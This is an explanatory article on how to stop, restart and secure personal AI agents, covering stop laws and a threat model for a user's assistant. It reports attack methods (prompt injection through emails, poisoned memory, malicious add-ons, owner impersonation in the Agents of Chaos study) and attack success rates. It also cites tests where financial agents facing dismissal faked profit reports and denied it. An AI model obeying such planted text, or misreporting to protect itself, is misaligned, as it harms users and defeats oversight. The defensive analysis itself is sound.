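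The US market access rule, 15c3-5, works mainly at an earlier stage, before orders reach the market. Brokers must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes this prevention as a primary focus of the rule. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) says the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions. A customer whose trading program is misbehaving therefore can't simply raise its own limits.

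The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. A limit that blocked orders automatically would have reduced the losses even while the staff were looking in the wrong place. Cancelling pending actions lets Ines stop a queued message, but it doesn't help once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. A limit in the payment tool protects her better against purchases she can't reverse.

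### Finding the cause before restarting

If Ines paused the assistant only to check a date, she can press resume. After a serious mistake or a suspected hijacking, she needs to know what went wrong. She should rely on the log and on other companies' records, because the model's explanation is poor evidence. *The Law of Stop* cites tests in which financial agents threatened with dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and then denied it.

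She should also look beyond the particular fault. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data. The company changed that system, but the SEC found that it did not consider whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems or for other reasons. The much larger failure came ten months later. If Ines's assistant pays a fake invoice, she can block the sender, but requiring her approval for every new payee would also help protect her from other fake senders.

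Ines may never find out exactly what happened, but her assistant need not stay off permanently. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and lifted the ban in November 2020, once they had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The return depended on proof that the risk had been removed. *The Law of Stop* points out that the grounding order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to be finished first. Ines can likewise restart her assistant without knowing which email misled it, if she has made sure that no email can cause the same payment again.

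### New credentials and less access

Before the assistant runs again, Ines or the deployer should compare the assistant's saved notes, standing orders, schedules and tools with a copy from before the trouble began. An instruction planted in its memory would survive the stop and take effect again after the restart. It is safest to start with an empty memory and restore only the notes she recognises. Even a clean old copy needs checking, as Knight's attempted repair showed. Last month's copy may include a scheduled payment to a supplier she no longer uses.

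She should issue new credentials only after that, because a program that is still compromised would get them too. Each service should have its own credentials, so that she can withdraw one set without disturbing the others. She also needs to change any password that appeared in an email or file the assistant could read, since someone may have copied it.

The assistant should come back with less access than it had. Article 8 of the European Commission regulation similarly requires trading firms to set limits before they introduce an algorithm. These limits cover the number and value of its orders, its positions, how many instruments it trades, and how many venues it trades on. Ines could let the assistant only read at first, then write drafts, then make purchases of up to €50 with her approval.

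A short run without mistakes is weak evidence that the assistant is ready for a higher limit. If it gets each purchase wrong with probability p, the chance of n correct purchases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 50 correct purchases in a row, the user can be about 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below 6 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take about 300. This assumes that later purchases resemble earlier ones, but an attacker may be waiting for the limit to rise.

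### Who decides that an agent may resume

Few laws address when a stopped system may restart. *The Law of Stop* surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that establishes who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the model and its operating records after a stop order, but it sets no conditions for restarting. The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that did not pass, came closer. If a user of a companion chatbot showed a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stay silent until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

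No such rule governed the return of Anthropic's withdrawn models in June 2026. Access returned in stages after the company had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that the government had pointed to. The sequence was sensible, but the parties had to work it out as they went along.

The rule for restarting is again clearer in trading. Under Article 15 of the European Commission regulation, a trading system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated automated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Article 5 also requires a person designated by senior management to authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update.

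Ines decides when to restart her own assistant. An organisation should name someone in advance to make that decision, preferably someone who isn't under pressure to get the agent's work done. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends a similar separation for orders held back by a firm's controls. Staff record why they released an order, and a supervisor separately reviews whether the reasons were good enough. A restart record could be equally short, giving the cause as far as anyone knows it, what has changed, which access the agent has regained and who agreed.

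A personal assistant that may have been hijacked should stay off by default until someone decides to restart it. If it restarted on a timer, an attacker could wait for the timer to run out. *The Law of Stop* recommends the opposite default for a government's emergency stop orders, which would expire after a short period unless the authority shows afresh that they are necessary. This protects companies from orders that nobody gets round to lifting.

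## Who may stop an agent, and how their identity is checked

Ines has the best claim to stop and restart her own assistant, but she won't always be the first to notice a problem. If it sends a client the same email 40 times overnight, the client will know before she does. The client can't switch the assistant off, and the company that runs it can but may not have noticed the emails. *The Law of Stop* describes this as a general problem with agents, in which whoever is entitled to stop one may be unable to, and whoever sees the danger may have neither the ability nor the right.

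### What each party can see, do and decide

| Party | What they can see | What they can stop | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her accounts and whatever the agent program shows her | The agent's access to her accounts, and the program if she runs it | Stop her own agent for any reason |
| Bystander | What the agent does to them | The agent's access to their own systems | Refuse to deal with the agent, but usually not switch it off |
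| Deployer | The program's logs | The program, its tools and its credentials | Whatever the law and its contract with the user allow |
| Provider | Requests to its model | The model's answers, for one customer or for all | Whatever the law and its terms of service allow |
| Public authority | Reports, and what companies disclose | Usually nothing directly | Order a company to act, in countries that give it this power |

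Bystanders are in the weakest position to stop an agent. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but couldn't switch off agents running on someone else's.

Most bystanders have no security team to turn to. *The Law of Stop* describes an oven whose agent lets it overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The paper proposes that such equipment have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. This makes sense for an oven because turning off the heat is nearly always safe and only someone in the kitchen can use the control. It would be harder to give Ines's assistant a control that needs no password, because anyone in the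 world can write to it.

### The escalator button

An escalator's stop button is one of the simplest controls. Anyone can see when a person is in trouble, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. The button can still fail in two opposite ways.

Sometimes nobody presses an escalator's stop button. In February 2026, a man lay trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. We can't tell from one rescue whether the campaign worked, but people may well hold back if they aren't sure they are allowed to press the button.

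People also sometimes press a stop button without cause. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London fines people who stop an escalator when there is no emergency, but if everyone nearby can reach the button, it may be impossible to find out who pressed it. *The Law of Stop* cites a British train operator that counted 219 malicious uses of train alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

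British trains now limit the harm by making the alarm's effect depend on where the train is. Anyone can still pull it, and at a platform this applies the brakes. Between stations, where an immediate stop could be dangerous, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform.

This works only if passengers know someone has received the alarm. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. If Ines's client reports the 40 emails, the program should reply at once with what it has done, such as "This assistant has stopped writing to you, and its owner has been told."

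### Easy to stop, harder to start

Stopping Ines's assistant by mistake usually wastes some of her time, but starting it or giving it more access by mistake can lose her €2,000 or her clients' files. The program should therefore require little proof of identity before a stop and strong proof before a start. The same applies to changes, so lowering a spending limit should be as easy as stopping the assistant, and raising one should be as hard as starting it.

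Railways had a similar rule in the nineteenth century. Guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction could stop a train with detonators, small charges that they carried and clipped to the rail, where a passing wheel set them off. A driver who heard one had to stop and could then proceed only with caution. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the driver to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

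Checking identity also takes time. Suppose Ines needs 40 seconds to enter the password and phone code required to stop the assistant. If the assistant is making a €40 purchase every five seconds, it will spend another €320 in that time. If she has lost her phone, she won't be able to complete the check.

Letting anyone stop an agent allows an attacker to keep it off. If Ines checks her phone every 15 minutes and restarts the assistant each time, someone who stops it again straight away can keep it off for an eight-hour day with 32 stop messages. A competitor could do this on the day a bid is due. Before taking money from Ines's bank account, a thief might switch off an agent that watches it for unusual payments.

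This is a good reason to limit what a stranger's stop can do, but not to abolish it:

| Action | Who may do it | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the assistant writing to one address | Whoever receives its messages there | A private link in the message |
| Pause or stop the assistant | Ines and anyone she has named | A device that is already signed in, or a stop-only code |
| Lower a limit or remove a tool | Ines | A device that is already signed in |
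| Restart, raise a limit, or add a tool or a person | Ines | Fresh proof, such as a fingerprint or a security key |

The private link works like the unsubscribe link in a newsletter. If someone else gets hold of it, they can only stop the assistant from writing to that one client. A similar control on a software project would have let Scott Shambaugh keep the OpenClaw agent out of matplotlib's discussions, though it wouldn't have removed the blog post about him.

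If someone repeatedly triggers false stops, the program should cancel the code that person is misusing and tell Ines, whose own button keeps working. If it ignores all stops for an hour instead, it may ignore a real one. An attacker could also lock Ines out by entering wrong passwords on purpose, since many services lock an account after several failed attempts. The stop should therefore still work on devices that were signed in before the lock.

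### An agent that obeyed a copied name

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied what happens when people other than an agent's owner give it orders. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, gave them email accounts and let them run any command. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. People talked to them mainly on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers could try anything on the agents, friendly or hostile. The aim was to find out which failures were possible, so the study doesn't give failure rates.

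One researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because a Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID was still the researcher's.

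The researcher then opened a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there, and it relied on the name and the tone of the messages. It complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, accepted a new name, and reassigned administrative access on the impostor's orders.

Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so a few failed attacks are weak evidence that an agent is safe. The experiment used early software and gave the agents far more freedom than most people would, but the weakness doesn't depend on those details. The model had to judge whether a user called "Chris" was really Chris, and it reached different answers in two channels.

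Strangers could often direct an agent without giving a false name. The two agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their owner, and refused mainly when a request looked openly suspicious.

In another test, a researcher named Alex, who was a stranger to Ash, complained that the agent had named him in a public post without his consent, which was true. He rejected each remedy Ash offered until it agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new wrote to it, because it had no way to block incoming messages. When its owner, Chris, told it in a chat message that it could stay, it agreed at once. Someone who had copied Chris's name might have been able to reverse the decision the same way.

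Owners can also misjudge the situation. Earlier in the study, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, thought they were in an endless loop, and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Checking the account instead of the conversation

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's fixed user ID to the agent's instructions, so that it can check the ID in every channel. They call this a partial remedy because not every service has a reliable ID. It also still leaves the check to the model. It is safer for ordinary software to do the checking before the model receives anything:

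1. Ines presses Stop in the app, which sends the command together with the credential from her login.
2. The server uses the credential to find the account that sent the command. This is authentication.
3. The server looks up whether that account may give this command to this agent. This is authorisation.
4. The gateway closes, and the program records who stopped the agent and when.
5. The app confirms that the agent has stopped.

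If a stranger writes "I am Ines, shut down now", the message goes to the model as conversation and has no effect on the switch. *The Law of Stop* also recommends keeping the switch separate from the conversation, so that the agent never judges whether a valid stop applies to it.

Ines should still be able to type "stop" in a chat app, since that is what people do when they are frightened. The program can check that the sender's fixed ID matches the one stored for her, then act on the word without going through the model.

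Authorisation needs its own step because someone whose identity is confirmed may still lack the right to give a particular instruction. Ines's bookkeeper, for example, may have no right to raise the spending limit. Agents need the same check. One researcher got Ash to follow rules in a document that the researcher could edit, and Ash then emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. An agent should be able to stop another agent only if a person has given the first agent's account that right.

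Each command should also carry a single-use number and an expiry time. Otherwise, someone who recorded yesterday's "restart" command could send it again today.

An account check shows which account sent a command, but not who was holding the phone. A thief with Ines's unlocked phone could stop her assistant, but he couldn't restart it with a higher limit if that requires her fingerprint. The main risk is then that he leaves the assistant off, which she can fix from another device.

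### Shared agents and absent users

Suppose Ines takes on two colleagues, Marc and Leila, who share the assistant with her. Marc sees a strange payment and pauses the assistant. Ten minutes later Leila needs a file and restarts it, so Marc's pause has protected nobody. Any of the three should be able to pause the assistant, but only Marc or Ines should be able to lift Marc's pause. Ines needs this power in case Marc goes on holiday and leaves the assistant off. The screen should show who paused it and why.

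A stop should also take priority over any instruction to continue, even one that arrives later. The program can offer Marc a separate option to end only a task he started.

When stopping an agent would affect many people, more people can be allowed to report a problem than to stop the agent. Since 2017, any employee at a Californian oil refinery may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Similarly, any of the housing association's 500 tenants could report a problem with its agent, and whoever is on duty could stop it.

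Agents can also keep working after their users have stopped paying attention. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days, designed a procedure for coordinating their work, and used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work. One agent also set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

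People who run software agents lose interest, change jobs, fall ill and die. In common-law countries, a human agent's authority generally ends when the person who granted it dies, but a software agent will keep running for as long as its credentials and payment card work. Permissions that expire help, but they may remain valid for weeks.

An employer can tie each agent to a named employee. When that person leaves and the company closes their account, the agent stops until someone else takes responsibility for it. A self-employed person like Ines has no IT department to do this, but she could give her bookkeeper or her sister a code that can only stop the assistant. She can share it more freely than a password, because anyone who got hold of it could interrupt the assistant's work but not restart it or open her mail.

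### Few laws require a stop

*The Law of Stop* surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. If they counted as one, the proportion would be seven out of 28.

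Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system. The table compares them with the main American proposal.

| Law | Who stops the system | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system, with a stop the provider must build in | Not specified | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer of a high-risk system | It has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk | Postponed to the same dates |
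| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The company or person who receives a request from the head of a central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or a state agency that requires them to act | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Large developers, on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident has occurred | Not enacted |

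The National Law Review reported the European postponement in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even when the two articles apply, they will probably do little for Ines, because they cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An assistant that books trains is unlikely to count as one.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the stop function but doesn't specify who may order its use. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend the system, but the deployer must judge the risk itself, relying largely on the provider's instructions. No public authority can order anyone to use the stop function, although authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a system. If a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, it takes over the provider's duties, even if the original company still runs the model and is better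 able to stop it.

Korea's law gives the government a more direct power, and the recipient of a request must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the head of any central agency can make a request and no dedicated body coordinates the agencies, so *The Law of Stop* questions whether the system would cope with a real emergency. The paper rates Vietnam's division of responsibilities as the most complete of any country's.

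China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. This is the rule closest to Ines's needs, but *The Law of Stop* leaves it out because the paper covers measures that stop a system or service, not those that affect a single user. That makes sense for a study of public control, but for someone with a personal agent, the right to make the company stop when she asks matters most.

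American states have mostly required developers to report incidents. California and New York have passed laws requiring reports of certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

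At the federal level, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. A company that received an order could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have to decide within five days, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court.

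The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. By 5 October it had 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and the bill tracker PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two further bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the US standards institute, develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents. Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other, the AI Emergency Button Act.

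### Should a government have a switch?

The case for letting a government switch off an agent is clearest when the agent harms people who have no contract with the company running it. The company loses money by shutting the agent down, and the victims can't shut it down themselves. Several companies may also have to act together. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. A participant later recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left.

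Several large AI companies have voluntarily agreed to show new models to the US authorities before release. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that this wouldn't stop a model still in testing, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face.

Both sides can cite the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. The government pointed to a way to bypass the safeguards, but it never published the order or stated its legal basis. Axios reported in a headline that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic then had to withdraw both models from everyone, including the security teams using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems.

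Congressman Ted Lieu's office (2026) argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* that the episode supports the bill, because the government "had to awkwardly use an export law". A law written for the purpose could have allowed a narrower order. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it followed a fair and transparent process set out in law.

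But it isn't clear that the bill would have covered the June case. According to *The Law of Stop*, the Secretary could act only after a defined incident had occurred, and Anthropic maintained that nobody had shown any harm. If Congress extended the power to cover threatened harm, the Secretary could act against more real dangers but could also make more mistakes. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to use the power, and that they might not have all the information. Much of their information would come from the company they were about to shut down.

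A broad stop can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

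A central switch would also attract attackers. If chips in data centres needed a message from the authorities every minute to keep working, as Nitzberg suggested, anyone who could block that message could shut down every system that depended on it. Without such chips, a government order has no effect until a company carries it out, as DW notes about the American bill.

On balance, giving governments a narrow power to stop the largest systems seems better than giving them none, because they will probably intervene in an emergency anyway, and in June the US government did so without publishing its reasons. *The Law of Stop* proposes sensible limits. Each order should name the activity it stops, spare other users as far as possible, give reasons, set conditions for resuming, and allow a prompt appeal. The American bill provides for an appeal but sets no time limit on an order and no conditions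 for resuming.

None of this justifies a government switch for personal assistants, since no official will be watching Ines's card. But an order against her provider could cut off her assistant in the middle of a task. Her screen should show that the provider has withdrawn the model and when it expects to restore it, so she doesn't mistake the outage for an attack.

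## How hackers gain influence over an agent

Ines loses some time if she mistakes an outage for an attack, but missing a real attack can do her much more harm. A hijacked assistant can book her train as usual while also sending her contracts to a stranger. Whoever sets up the agent can find out where an attack could start by writing a threat model, which describes who might interfere with a system, how they could do it and what harm would follow.

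### A threat model for Ines's assistant

The first step is to list everything the assistant reads and who can write to each source.

| What the assistant reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Ines's instructions | Ines, and anyone who gets into her account |
| Her mailbox | Anyone who knows her address |
| Her files | Ines, clients who share folders with her, and anyone whose attachment she has saved |
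| Web pages | The site's owner, its advertisers, and anyone who can post a comment or a review |
| Descriptions and results of tools | The tool's developer, and anyone who takes over the developer's account |
| Its own saved notes | The assistant, which may have copied from any other source |
| Messages from other agents | Those agents' users, and anyone who can influence the agents |

Only Ines's instructions are supposed to direct the assistant. The other six sources can all contain text from people she has never met, and the assistant has to read most of them to be of much use.

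The second step is for Ines to list what the assistant can do: search her private data, send email, share or delete files, pay by card, and change its own settings or tools. If it can read all seven sources and take all five kinds of action in one session, there are 35 routes from a source to an action. For each route, she can ask who could write the source's text and what the worst result would be. On the route from web pages to the payment card, the owner of any site the assistant visits might be able to spend up to €2,000.

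Some actions are dangerous only in combination. An assistant that can search a user's mailbox can leak years of correspondence only if it can also communicate with someone other than the user, for example by sending email.

A standard checklist can reveal threats that these two lists miss. In *Threat Analysis of Software Agents in Online Banking and Payments*, Ngalo, Xiao and colleagues applied Microsoft's STRIDE checklist to browsers, banking apps and other programs that stand between a customer and a bank. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privileges. In Ines's case, an attacker might impersonate her, alter an invoice in her files, leave her unable to prove that she didn't order a payment, read her contracts, keep the assistant switched off, or get it to raise its own spending limit.

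Ngalo and colleagues then ranked the threats with a second Microsoft method, DREAD, which gives each threat five scores from 1 to 10 and averages them. The scores below are invented to show how DREAD works for Ines.

| | A hostile email | Malicious software on her laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 8 | 10 |
| Likelihood of success | 3 | 9 |
| Ease of attempting it | 9 | 4 |
| Number of users affected | 9 | 1 |
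| Difficulty of finding and fixing it | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 7.4 | 6.2 |

The email ranks first largely because an attacker can send it to many people at once. That matters to a provider with a million customers, but Ines cares mainly about what happens to her. Without the number of users affected, the email averages 7.0 and the laptop 7.5, so the laptop ranks above the email. The scores are only judgments, and a provider's ranking may not suit its customers.

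### Instructions hidden in emails, pages and files

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of text, which includes both Ines's request and a stranger's email. The agent program can put markers around the email, and developers train models not to obey text inside them. But this training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from doing so.

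Older software had a similar problem with databases, where a customer could type a command into a box meant for a name. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. They can't do the same for a language model, because it has to process an email's meaning to summarise it, and it does this with the same machinery it uses to process its user's instructions.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

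Hidden instructions can look like ordinary messages rather than commands. Lang (2026) reports that early attackers edited Wikipedia articles to add direct orders to AI agents, but that OpenAI now compares the problem to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into breaking the rules. In an example from researchers at the security company Radware, the malicious email looked like routine company correspondence. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases is unlikely to catch such an email. According to Lang, OpenAI acknowledged that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before triggering its countermeasures.

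These attacks have worked on widely used products. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) describes how hidden instructions made the chatbot Grok leak users' full chat histories without the user clicking on anything. Adversa AI discovered the flaw itself, but it sells security testing for agents and so benefits from the publicity. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes an earlier case called EchoLeak, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot could also give away data without any action by the user, so advice not to click on strange links would not have helped in either case.

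### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If an attacker gets a hidden instruction into those notes, the agent may load it in every later session. Suppose an attacker uses an email to plant an instruction in the notes of Ines's assistant, which starts 20 sessions a day and loads its notes each time. The instruction would reach the model 600 times in 30 days, even if Ines deleted the email on the first day.

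Notes also tend to omit where their information came from. A stranger might email that one of Ines's suppliers has changed banks. If the assistant saves only the new account number, it may later treat the number as something Ines told it. A saved instruction can also go unused until it becomes relevant, perhaps when the supplier's next invoice arrives three weeks later. By then the stranger's email may be far back in the log.

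The security company Reco tests for poisoned memory separately from compromised tool responses. This makes sense because a test that starts every session with an empty memory can't detect poisoned memory.

A hacker can influence an agent through a shared document that the agent consults regularly, such as the rules that Ash followed in *Agents of Chaos*. Anyone who can edit the document can change the agent's instructions without sending it another message.

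### Malicious tools and add-ons

A tool can give an attacker influence in two ways. The prompt includes the tool's description so that the model can use the tool at the right time, and an attacker can put a prompt injection in that description. The tool is also a program that runs with whatever access the user has given it, so it can do harm without influencing the model.

An attack on an agent may have little to do with its model. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security discovered that postmark-mcp, an add-on that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Postmark had not made the add-on. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, and the copying began with version 1.0.16.

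Suppose Ines had installed this add-on. The assistant would have made a normal request to send an email, and she could have checked the recipient and the text and found both correct. Even a model that resists every prompt injection would not have protected her. Checking the add-on carefully on the day she installed it would not have protected her either if she let it update itself later.

Some add-ons contain only text, such as a file that gives the assistant a personality or a set of working habits. *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a blog post by the vendor ClawSouls, argues that a model that is hard to trick will still carry out a malicious instruction in such a file, because the user installed the file for the model to follow. ClawSouls has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point is sound. Prompt injection tests measure whether a model follows instructions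 from someone it shouldn't obey, and here the user has told the model to follow the file.

Attackers can also imitate or modify the agent program. Ngalo and colleagues describe how someone can take an application apart, change it and repackage it so that it looks the same but steals passwords or alters payments in the background. Anyone who downloads an agent from an unofficial site runs this risk even before the agent reads any emails.

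### Stolen credentials

An attacker who has copied an agent's credentials can use them without going through the agent. If a thief uses the credentials of Ines's assistant to read her mail, the assistant's log will show nothing unusual, because it records only what the assistant does.

In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts with the software firm Salesforce. Google's threat intelligence team found that the attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys. The thefts began as early as 8 August, and Salesloft, the company behind Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August.

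Each of those companies had connected its account to an outside agent whose supplier held the tokens, so the hackers could get in without the company making a mistake with its own passwords. If Ines subscribes to a web service that runs her assistant, her threat model should therefore include the service's servers and staff.

### Messages from other agents

Ines may have reason to distrust a client's agent even if she trusts the client. If a stranger has hijacked the agent through an email, its next message to her assistant will still come from a genuine account and may refer to a real project. Checking the sender's identity won't reveal that the stranger influenced the message.

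An attack can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose every hijacked assistant writes to ten others. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of hijacking its recipient, each hijacked assistant hijacks one more on average. The chain tends to die out below that rate and can grow above it. If each assistant writes to 20 others, the threshold is 5 per cent. A success rate that looks tolerable for one agent can therefore be dangerous among agents that exchange many messages.

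This simple model assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently. But agents that run on the same AI model may well fall for the same text, so if one message works, the next is more likely to work.

### The hostile host

A program can't easily keep secrets from the computer that runs it, or stop that computer from changing it. Writers on mobile agents called this the hostile host problem in the 1990s, when they expected agents to travel between computers owned by strangers. An agent looking for a cheap flight might visit one airline's computer after another. A dishonest airline could read the highest price the agent was allowed to pay, erase a competitor's offer from its memory, or copy the agent and run it repeatedly to see how it responds.

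Most of today's agents run on a single computer, which belongs to the user, the deployer or a cloud company. Whoever controls that computer can take Ines's tokens, rewrite the assistant's instructions, remove its spending limit and display "Stopped" while the assistant is still running. Her bank's limits would still hold, because the bank enforces them on another computer.

Ngalo and colleagues gave their highest rating, 9 out of 10, to attacks from inside the user's browser. A malicious extension can read unencrypted passwords and card details, and may be able to send a payment to someone else. Encrypting the connection to the bank doesn't prevent this, because the browser has to decrypt whatever it shows the user.

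An agent that can run code gives attackers a new way to take over the computer it runs on. A single email can give an attacker lasting control if a hidden instruction in it gets the agent to install a program. Otherwise, an attacker has to break into Ines's laptop another way, and could then rob her without using the assistant. The most important routes for her are prompt injection, malicious add-ons and stolen credentials, because an outsider can attempt each of them without first getting into her computer.

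### How often prompt injection succeeds

Nearly all published figures on hijacking concern prompt injection, probably because it is the easiest route to test repeatedly. Testers plant hostile instructions in material an agent will read and measure how often the agent follows them, which is called the attack success rate.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered using tools, writing code and operating a computer through its screen. Of the attacks, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several families of models, so the weakness isn't limited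 to one company's models.

The security company Gray Swan has continued to hold these competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

Gray Swan also turns the best attacks into a fixed test. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.1 followed a hidden instruction 0.1 per cent of the time when the attacker had one attempt. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 1.0 per cent of cases. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4 and 4.8 per cent. The models were tested without Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection, but with its general filters on.

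Given 15 attempts, attackers never succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it used tools, but they succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases when it worked by looking at a screen and clicking. An assistant that opens Ines's mailbox through a mail tool may therefore be safer than one that operates her browser.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 in other ways. In the table, "safeguards" means a check for hidden instructions in incoming material and, in the browser test, a second check on the agent's actions.

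| Setting | Scenarios and attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
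| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The browser result is encouraging, but even with no successes in 1,100 attempts, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be nearly 0.3 per cent. The attacks were also prepared against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted them to Fable 5.1 might do better.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

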